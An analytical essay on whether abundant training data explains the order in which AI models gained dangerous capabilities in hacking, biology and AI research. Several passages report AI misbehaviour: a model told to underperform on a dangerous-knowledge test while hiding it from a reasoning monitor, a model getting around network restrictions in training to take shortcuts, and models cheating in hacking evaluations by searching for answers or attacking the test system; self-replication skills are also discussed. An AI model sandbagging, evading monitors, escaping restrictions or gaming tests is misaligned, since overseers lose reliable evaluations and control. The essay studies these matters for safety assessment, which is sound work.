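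If each model learns from the output of the one before, errors can build up. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's training documents discusses a rare disease, and the model generates 1,000 documents for its successor, each with the same chance of discussing it. There is a 37% chance that none of them will. If that happens and the successor has no other data, neither it nor any later model in the chain will learn about the disease. Rare subjects disappear first, so scarcity would be an even bigger handicap than it is in human data.

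In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term "model collapse" for the decline in models trained on earlier models' output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next version, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in each round.

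Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, they could work out the result exactly. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first model. With accumulation it is

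1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the error of the first model. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. The later terms are small because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Experiments with language, image and molecule models showed the same contrast.

So model collapse is a real problem for developers who discard human data, but few have any reason to do that. A verifier also helps by removing wrong answers before they enter the training set. AlphaProof had both safeguards, since Lean checked every new proof and human proofs stayed in the training data throughout. However, removing errors doesn't necessarily preserve variety. If a model always solves a type of problem the same way, all its correct solutions will be examples of that one method.

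### How expensive is practice?

In reinforcement learning, a model gets little information from each attempt. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens and the verifier returns only a pass or a fail, the model receives at most one bit. If it passes once in 1,000 attempts, it receives an average of about a hundredth of a bit per attempt. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text, by contrast, gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token.

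In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models to estimate how much computation reinforcement learning takes. Raising a model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times more training computation. Letting the model think about 100 times longer on each question produced the same improvement. Ord thought a gain as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would take roughly a million times more training computation.

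Early gains were nonetheless cheap because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at the same cost as pretraining. Ord expected gains to stop being cheap after roughly one more tenfold increase.

The estimate is rough because it relies heavily on one kind of test and because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of the most important chart. It also assumes that methods stay the same. A year later, OpenAI's internal model was solving open research problems at a cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000 each. Ord did expect models to keep improving by thinking for longer, and three hours on one problem is a long time. But the high cost of practice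 evidently didn't prevent rapid progress in mathematics.

If Ord is even approximately right about the cost, human data are still valuable in fields with excellent verifiers, because a developer who can buy good examples will often reach a given success rate for less money than one who has to rely on trial and error.

### When checking is slow, noisy or a matter of taste

Slow checks limit how often the loop can run. If a program's tests take ten seconds, one computer can check 10,000 attempts in about 28 hours. Checking 10,000 diets in two-year trials of 100 people each would require a million volunteers. Many laboratory experiments fall between these extremes. Running checks in parallel can make up for slowness, but each check still costs money.

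Verifier errors do the most damage when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, and its verifier rejects 99% of wrong answers and accepts every correct one. In 100,000 attempts, the model will produce 100 correct answers and 99,900 wrong ones, and the verifier will accept about 1,000 of the wrong ones. Only 9% of the accepted answers are then correct, so training mostly reinforces the kinds of wrong answers that the verifier misses. If the model succeeded half the time, 99% of the accepted answers would be correct. A field with an imperfect verifier therefore needs more human data at the start than a field with a perfect one.

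Where quality is a matter of judgement, as in writing or strategic advice, developers often train a second model to predict human ratings and use it as the verifier. This is fast and scalable, but it measures what the raters liked, so a confident essay with a subtle mistake may well score higher than a correct one full of qualifications. Training against such a verifier can make a model better at impressing people without making it better at the task, so human examples and careful human review should matter longest in these fields.

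### Companies choose which fields have data

People can make a task easier to check. Wei points out that reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but becomes unnecessary once someone has written thorough tests. Writing tests, hiring experts and building simulated workplaces all cost money, so companies do these things where they expect a return. Software is the clearest case, because AI developers both sell coding tools and use them in their own research. For hacking, developers could also adopt automatically scored exercises that security companies and universities had already built.

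How much data a field has depends partly on developers' priorities. A field with few customers may stay short of training data even if the data would be cheap to make, while a lucrative one can go from scarcity to abundance in a year. A company that buys data for a field will usually also give it more computation, better tests and more of its researchers' time, so ability and data would rise together even if the data contributed little. To measure the effect of the data alone, a developer would have to buy the same amount for each of several randomly chosen fields and compare their progress with that of the fields it left out, which no company has much commercial reason to do.

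## In what order have dangerous capabilities arrived?

No company has run such an experiment on dangerous capabilities, so the best evidence is the order in which models acquired them. For a fair test, we have to rank the fields by how much data they have before looking at that order. The fields here are the three that OpenAI tracks: hacking, biology (which it groups with chemistry) and AI research (which it calls self-improvement).

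### How much public data does each field have?

Biology has by far the largest literature. PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers, holds the full text of over 10 million articles. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, which suggests a total of somewhat under 2 million for those eleven years. Academic papers on computer security probably number a few hundred thousand at most.

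But most of what a model could learn about hacking is in code, not papers. The Stack v2, a research collection of public source code, contains about 900 billion tokens after cleaning. If a paper averages 8,000 tokens, the articles in PubMed Central come to around 80 billion, less than a tenth as much. Counting code puts hacking well ahead of biology, but it doesn't show whether hacking or AI research has more data, because both consist largely of reading, writing and repairing programs and the same tokens count toward each.

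Biology again has the most data if measurements of nature count. UniProt, the main public protein database, has roughly 200 million sequences, or about 70 billion amino acids at a typical length of 350. Evo 2's training data contains 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, about ten times the number of tokens in The Stack v2, although a DNA letter has only four possible values and so carries much less information than a token of code.

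MaveDB, the largest public collection of measured mutation effects, contains over 7 million labelled outcomes. The nearest equivalent in hacking is the CVE list, a public catalogue of more than 300,000 known software flaws. These totals are hard to compare because a MaveDB entry is a score for one altered sequence, while a CVE record identifies a flawed program and briefly describes the flaw, usually without a working attack. MaveDB also has no entries for most known proteins. AI research has no comparable public collection that pairs changes in how a leading model was trained with the results.

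Hackers publish more about how they work than biologists or AI developers do. Players in capture-the-flag contests, who break into deliberately vulnerable programs, have posted tens of thousands of write-ups, many of them step by step. A few biologists make their lab notebooks public. AI developers almost never publish similar records. The best-known exception is a 114-page log that Meta released in 2022, in which its engineers recorded crashes and restarts while training the language model OPT-175B.

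| Kind of data | Hacking | Biology | AI research | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | A few hundred thousand at most | Over 10 million in full text | Under 2 million (2013–2023) | Biology, AI research, hacking |
| Code | About 900 billion tokens | A small share of the same code | About 900 billion tokens, shared with hacking | Hacking and AI research tied, then biology |
| Measurements of nature | None | About 200 million protein sequences, trillions of DNA letters | None | Biology, then the others tied |
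| Labelled outcomes | Over 300,000 recorded flaws | Over 7 million mutation effects | No comparable collection | Biology, hacking, AI research |
| Records of work | Tens of thousands of contest write-ups | A few open notebooks | A few training logs | Hacking, then the others roughly tied |

The five kinds of data give five different rankings. The hypothesis is usually about language models' pretraining data, so text and code together are the most natural choice. Because there is far more code than scientific prose, the hypothesis then predicts that hacking and AI research will come early and biology late.

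### The companies' decisions

OpenAI has the most complete public record, because it rates its major models in all three fields.

| Model | Date | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High, as a precaution | Below High |
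| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High, as a precaution | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

When OpenAI released o3, its safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in any of the three fields. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It gave a similar explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

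The next step in hacking came quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on July 9, 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and build pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. By August 7, OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by the start of September it had given Astra that rating. But Astra passed none of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level in biology.

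AI research reached High last. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating on its release in November, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying *externally*, so an unreleased model may have reached High before November.

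OpenAI's High ratings therefore came in the order biology, hacking, AI research, but its older ratings give a different order. Until April 2025 its framework also had a Medium level. Biology reached Medium in September 2024 with o1-preview, "model autonomy" (a broader category that included self-improvement) in January 2025 with o3-mini, and hacking in February 2025 with the research tool Deep Research. Hacking was thus the last to reach Medium, the second to reach High and the first to reach Critical. The stock of public code can't have changed enough in those nineteen months to explain the reversal, though the training data that OpenAI made or bought may well have changed enough.

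Other companies' decisions don't show which dangerous capability arrived first. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Like OpenAI, it called this a precaution. But Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for hacking, only a commitment to keep studying it, so hacking could not have been the first capability to trigger stronger safeguards.

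Google DeepMind sets an early-warning "alert threshold" somewhat below each of its danger levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for hacking in spring 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that August. The order was the reverse at OpenAI that year, though its models were broadly similar in ability. The most likely reason is that the two companies set their thresholds at different levels.

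### The British tests

The AI Security Institute has an advantage over the companies, in that it gives models from different developers the same tests. Its dates, one for each field, are:

- **Biology:** the beginning of 2024, when a model first beat people with biology PhDs on open-ended questions.
- **Hacking:** 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task.
- **Autonomy:** mid-2025, when the best models succeeded at more than 40% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. In late 2023 they had managed under 5%.

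Biology is first again, but the autonomy milestone concerns software in general rather than AI research, and it isn't set at expert level. The date for biology also depends on the test. Models first beat specialists at giving laboratory advice based on photographs in mid-2025, well over a year after they had beaten them on written questions.

The institute also measured hacking and software work in nearly the same way. It estimated how long each hacking task would take a human expert, and found that the length of task models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Models became able to do about an hour's hacking and about an hour's software work at around the same time. One would expect this if both abilities depend on the same public code, but also if models were getting better at long tasks of every kind. The institute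 cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI, which found similar trends in mathematics and in operating a computer by sight.

The comparison suggests that the nine-month gap between OpenAI's High ratings for hacking and AI research was due more to where the company set its thresholds than to how quickly the underlying skills grew. The evidence is limited because ordinary software tasks leave out much of an AI researcher's work.

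### Which ranking fits?

The next table shows how many pairs of fields each ranking puts in the right order. Ties don't count. For the Critical level, only pairs that include hacking count, because the other two fields haven't reached that level.

| Ranking by | Medium: biology, AI research, hacking | High: biology, hacking, AI research | Critical: hacking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
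| Code | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Measurements of nature | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Labelled outcomes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Records of work | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Every column has at least one perfect score and at least one zero, so anyone defending the hypothesis has to name the kind of data in advance.

Ranking capabilities by labelled outcomes gets a perfect score at the High level, but the explanation behind it doesn't make sense. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers helping a novice make a *known* threat, and measured effects of mutations have little to do with that. They matter for designing something new, which is part of the Critical threshold that no model has reached. Papers and laboratory manuals are much more relevant to helping a novice, but ranking by papers puts hacking and AI research in the wrong order.

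The ranking by text and code together, the most natural version of the hypothesis, gets both of its predictions wrong at the High level, though it correctly puts hacking ahead of biology at the Critical level. Its biggest failure is AI research, which shares its code with hacking and has more papers, but reached High later and hasn't reached Critical. Plausibly, public code is only a small part of what an AI researcher needs to learn, and the important part is in private records. But accepting that explanation means giving up on predicting the order from the volume of public data.

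### Persuasion

Two other capabilities are further tests, because the data for them are so different. Material for learning persuasion is about as abundant as anything on the internet. Nobody has a good count, but it includes advertisements, speeches, opinion columns and a large share of online arguments. Some of it even has labelled outcomes. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and formally credit any reply that changes their mind.

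Persuasion arrived early, as the hypothesis predicts. OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline Medium in persuasion in August 2024, before any of the other fields reached that level. In the company's tests on ChangeMyView posts, raters found arguments from its models of that period more persuasive than roughly 80–90% of human replies. The AI Security Institute reports that models have become more persuasive since.

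This supports the hypothesis, but we would expect the same result if capabilities that tolerate errors arrived first. An argument doesn't have to work on everyone, and a weak sentence seldom ruins it, whereas one wrong step can ruin an experiment or a cyberattack. Persuasion also depends on more than the amount of pretraining text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to the person.

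There is also no later date to compare, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025. Persuasion will not receive a High rating unless the company resumes tracking it.

### Self-replication

A model replicates itself if it obtains a copy of its own parameters, gets access to another computer, starts the copy there and keeps it running. There must have been very few examples of an AI system doing this for models to learn from. If the number of direct examples determined the order in which dangerous capabilities appear, self-replication should be among the last.

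The AI Security Institute tests the component skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. Two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025, before OpenAI had rated any model High in hacking or AI research.

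The most likely explanation is that examples of the individual steps are common, even though examples of complete self-replication are rare. The internet is full of instructions for renting a server, copying files and restarting a program after a crash, and malware researchers have written about self-copying programs for decades. Models likewise handled unseen combinations of familiar objects well in the picture study by Wiedemer and colleagues. Self-replication is therefore good evidence against predicting capabilities by counting direct examples, but not against the idea that plentiful data on the individual steps matters.

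The institute also simplified the tasks and tested them separately, so the gain from 5% to 60% is less alarming than it sounds. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine it ran on. In a real attempt, a model would also have to avoid detection.

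No one has measured persuasion, self-replication, hacking, biology and AI research against thresholds of comparable difficulty, so the ranking of three fields can't be extended to all five.

### How much can three fields show?

The biggest problem is that some thresholds are higher than others. Suppose models improved equally fast in two fields, but a company set the threshold at a beginner's ability in one and at an experienced professional's in the other. Models would reach the beginner's threshold first, however much data either field had. OpenAI's High thresholds may differ by this much or more.

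A second difficulty is that some ratings are precautionary. A company that is more worried about biology will declare a threshold there on weaker evidence, so the date partly reflects how worried it is. If we count only the firmer ratings, hacking had reached Critical, which is above High, by September 2026, and AI research had reached High by November. Biology, which OpenAI still described as High on a precautionary basis in September, would then move from first to last.

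Tests can also make an ability appear to arrive later than it did. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and in 2025 the AI Security Institute found no model that deliberately did badly without being told to. But the result means that a low score is becoming weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

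Even with perfect thresholds and tests, three fields would be too few to test the prediction. A random ranking would be completely right one time in six, and would get at least two of the three pairs right half the time. Scientists often require a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, and no ranking of three fields can meet that standard.

Bayesian arithmetic gives the same answer. Suppose someone is 30% confident in the strong version of the hypothesis and generously assumes that it guarantees the correct order. If they made one ranking in advance and it turned out to be completely right, their confidence should rise to 72%. If they had tried four rankings and one had matched, it should rise only to 39%, because four of the six possible orders would have counted as a success.

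Adding fields would give stronger evidence. With ten, for example, only about one random ranking in twenty would have a rank correlation above 0.56 with the true order, so even a moderately accurate ranking would count as evidence.

The gaps between the dates may be slightly more informative than their order. All three fields reached OpenAI's High level within sixteen months, from July 2025 to November 2026, although the quantities of data in the first table differ by factors of ten to several thousand. A general ability rising in all fields at once would explain the short gaps fairly easily, but steeply diminishing returns to data would also keep them short. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, ten times more data reduces the data term by a factor of only 2.3, and at the pace of 2026 the field with less data might make up that difference within a model generation or two.

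## Why did hacking ability advance so fast?

Plentiful data is one of four plausible reasons why hacking went from last to first in OpenAI's ratings within nineteen months, and the four lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | Why it would help with hacking | What we should see if it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and security writing | Models learn from hundreds of billions of tokens of code, and from published accounts of flaws | Steady progress, similar skill in all models trained on the public internet, and weak results on flaws nobody has written about |
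| Exercises that a computer can score at once | A program can tell whether an attack worked, so a model can practise | Sudden gains in models that practised, larger in hacking than in other work |
| Transfer from coding | Breaking a program takes much the same understanding as repairing one | Hacking and software skills rising together, even in models that never practised hacking |
| Longer unaided work | A real attack has many steps | The largest gains on long tasks, and better results when a model has more time |

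### How quickly did the scores rise?

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, which a model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises by how much experience a person would need. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time at apprentice level, which requires less than a year of experience. Two years later, they succeeded half the time. At expert level, no model could complete any task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

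OpenAI's scores rose even more abruptly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The scoring method makes the improvement look larger than it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives credit for an exercise if at least one of twelve attempts would succeed. If all the exercises were equally hard, raising the success rate of a single attempt from about 3% to 11% would be enough to produce the same scores.

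Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main cause was the models' ability to work for long periods. That may be right, but Codex-Max is also a specialised coding model, so transfer from coding could have produced some of the gain. Matin added that any defended system would easily catch the kind of brute-force attack that relies on working for a long time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) again measured the length of task a model can complete, but at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI based task lengths on timed attempts by human experts for over a third of its exercises and on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks 16 minutes long.

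In November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which take an expert between eight and twelve hours. The institute had no tasks longer than these, so it couldn't measure the model's limit.

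The 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks over the same period. So hacking improved about as fast as programming in general until early 2026. That fits transfer from programming, longer unaided work and a shared supply of public code about equally well. It fits less well with the idea that practice at hacking was already adding a large advantage.

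### What improved when the data stayed the same?

Some of the gains came without further training, and so without new data. When AISI gave one leading model better instructions and tools, its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary setup needed.

More working time also helps. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. It let models use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit in its study of task length, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and setting off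 alarms carried no penalty, so the results apply only to small, weakly defended systems.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, some of the improvement may be luck. But Anthropic is unlikely to have repeated pretraining between the two versions, so a larger supply of public text probably doesn't explain any real improvement. Long attacks also magnify small gains. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of completing them all.

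### Did Anthropic train Mythos to hack?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defence, attributes the model's hacking ability to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". "Agentic" here means that the model can carry out long programming jobs with tools. Anthropic's security researchers likewise wrote that the ability was a by-product of general improvements and that they had not explicitly trained the model to have it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stated that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks. That is a stronger claim, because a developer can include some security exercises among many coding tasks without intending to teach the model to hack.

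If Anthropic's account is correct, the leap in hacking ability came mainly from investment in ordinary software work and didn't require extra data about hacking. Someone counting security papers and hacking exercises would have missed that cause. Mythos Preview may still have needed public descriptions of security flaws, which were presumably in its pretraining data, as they were in other models'.

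*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay written without inside information, argues instead that Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning directly on hacking tasks. Its reasons are that there is plenty of public software to practise on, attacks are much easier to check than to devise, and Anthropic already had suitable exercises from its safety tests. It also notes that Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at programming and less at most other things, whereas a larger pretrained model should have improved more evenly.

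However, Mythos Preview did improve in general. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability, which rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before this model's release as it had earlier, depending on where the trend is split. The company attributes the faster rise to advances by its human researchers. The general improvement makes Anthropic's account of the hacking skill more believable, though the model could easily have had some dedicated practice as well.

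Mythos Preview also had some practice that Anthropic hadn't intended. The company reported that in about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut. That would be 10,000 cases in a training run of 100 million episodes. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded some of these cases, but nobody has shown that they taught the model anything it couldn't already do.

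A later pair of models provides better evidence. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on hacking tasks, but the model still became much better at them. It came close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks. This suggests that transfer from coding can supply most of the skill of finding flaws but only part of the skill of exploiting them. The two models may differ in size and in much else besides their security training, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

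### Finding flaws and using them

Epoch AI draws the same distinction. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an attack from a known flaw, and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance in *finding* flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were searching much harder. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four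 false alarms.

Models therefore seem to have become good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. This gives some support to the data-abundance hypothesis, because public records describe far more flaws than working attacks. But exploiting a flaw also takes more steps and leaves less room for error than finding one, which would produce the same order. And when models did get better at building attacks, it happened within months, without comparable growth in the number of published examples.

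### Memory or skill?

A model can score well on old flaws by remembering them, since the internet contains descriptions, fixes and sometimes complete attacks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, the set of old flaws on which Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and exploited a different flaw from the following year, which supports OpenAI's concern about contamination.

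Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview used the flaw that Astra couldn't use to build a more reliable attack than any publicly known one. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the same plan privately with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique. So even an old flaw can test skill, but only if someone reads how the model solved it.

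A more systematic approach is to test models on flaws that became public after training. OpenAI's newer set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine meets this condition, so Astra's large lead over Sol on that set can't come from remembering the answers. But comparing the two sets doesn't show how much memorization inflated the older score, because they are scored differently. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, while the comparison on the newer flaws counts only complete success.

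OpenAI also reports several tests on unpublished programs or unknown flaws:

| Test | Could memory supply the answer? | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 old public flaws | Yes | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench: working out what 262 compiled programs do without their source code | Hardly, since they come from 19 private projects | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets | Hardly, since all but one of the flaws were unknown | 4.5% | 45.5% |
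| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Not always, since some successes used unknown flaws | 15% | 38% |

Astra's lead is bigger in each of the last three rows than in the first. The first row understates the improvement because Astra couldn't score above 100%, but the others leave little doubt that most of the improvement is skill. However, Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

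OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser. They gave the model no ideas and intervened only for safety and to check the results. Astra took 29 hours to defeat a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A model that lost track of its work after an hour could hardly have done this, however much code it had been trained on.

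Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested them on twelve flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All twelve became public after the models' training data ended. Given eight attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all twelve in simulation.

These results rule out memory of particular flaws as the main explanation, but hacking ability may still depend on public data. A new flaw may resemble hundreds of old ones, and a model may have learned the general pattern from published accounts. Researchers could test this by training a leading model without any security writing and then giving it the same tests. Roland and colleagues' filtering experiment used much smaller models and included no such tests.

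### Could cheating explain the scores?

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system running the test. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the program that looked for cheating could have missed some.

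Cheating probably doesn't account for much of the rise. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published scores and knows of no successful cheating in them. It also found that more capable models didn't cheat more often. Even if 7.8% of Mythos Preview's expert-level runs had been undetected cheating scored as success, counting them as failures would lower its score only from 73% to about 65%.

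How strictly a test defines success can change how large an improvement looks. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 old flaws, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. Opus 4.6 broke into 36 and used the intended flaw in 15. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded about six times as often as Opus 4.6 if every break-in counts, and about ten times as often if only those using the intended flaw count.

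### How much of the rise can data explain?

Public code probably explains why models could start learning to hack so early, but it explains much less of the acceleration since late 2024. Suppose usable public code had doubled by February 2026, which is a generous assumption. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the part of a model's error that more data can remove would have fallen by 22%. If the chance of a mistake at each step of an attack had fallen by the same proportion, models could have completed tasks that were about 29% longer. The trend AISI measured implies that the tasks became roughly ten times longer. The calculation is crude, because nobody knows how error in predicting text translates into mistakes in an attack, but the gap is very large.

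Differences between developers are also evidence against public data being the bottleneck. Any developer can collect public code, yet the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still trail closed models. AISI found that two of them performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Closed developers have more computation and better private training material, so the gap doesn't show which matters more.

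Data abundance still mattered, because public code gives models programs to practise on as well as text to read. It also helped make coding tools good enough to sell, which gave companies a reason to invest in more practice. The first three causes all favour hacking, and the second and third partly depend on the first. We therefore can't tell from hacking alone how fast progress would have been with the same practice but a tenth of the code.

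*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicts that existing open models could reach a similar level of hacking ability by about April 2027 if their developers add the right exercises. If that happens without new pretraining, it would be partial evidence that the models had already trained on enough public code and lacked only practice.

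## Why is biology both early and late?

Biology is a better test of the data-abundance hypothesis than hacking, because nearly every hacking task draws on the same stock of public code, while biology tasks differ widely in how much data is available. They range from answering written questions, on which biologists have published millions of papers, to designing proteins with new functions, for which there may be hardly any measurements. If the hypothesis is right, models should have mastered the well-documented tasks first. That would also explain why OpenAI's models reached High in biology before any other field but haven't reached Critical.

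### In what order did models master the tasks?

The AI Security Institute has tested models on a series of these tasks. The last column is a rough judgement of how much public material a model could learn from.

| Task | When models first succeeded | Standard | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended questions | Early 2024 | Better than biologists with PhDs, who scored 38% | Very plentiful |
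| Diagnosing a failed experiment from a description | Mid-2024 | Better than experts, who scored 44% | Limited, since few people publish failures |
| Writing a laboratory protocol | Late 2024 | At least 5 out of 10 for feasibility | Plentiful |
| Giving advice based on laboratory photographs | Mid-2025 | Better than experts, who scored 42–64% | Limited |
| Designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish | Not yet in the 2025 report | A complete, correct sequence | Plentiful |

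The order fits the hypothesis only loosely. Biologists publish far more protocols than accounts of failed experiments, yet models became good at diagnosing failures a few months before they could write a workable protocol. The plasmid task needs only public sequences and standard methods. Models could find the right sequences in online databases, even when the instructions didn't name them, but made mistakes such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

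Tolerance for error explains the plasmid result better than scarce data does. Advice about a failed experiment can be useful even if part of it is wrong, but a single misplaced piece in a plasmid makes it different from the one intended.

Models also do well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, which presents the concerns of the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, reports that specialists scored 22% in their own areas and the best models about 45%. It concludes that AI already surpasses top virologists at troubleshooting that depends on tacit knowledge. That may be too strong, because somebody had to write down every question and answer, so the test can cover only the know-how that experts managed to put into words.

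### Does documentation make the difference?

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) compared eight models with experienced biologists on three computer-based tasks. Two of the tasks, designing pieces of DNA that fit together and programming a laboratory robot, have good public documentation. Nobody has published a method for the third, which is getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

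The best models scored 100% on both documented tasks, while the biologists averaged 33% on the DNA design task and 20% on the robot task. Models did worst on the undocumented task, where the biologists averaged 22%. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that led the work, attributes the models' weaker performance on this task partly to the missing documentation and partly to the creativity it required.

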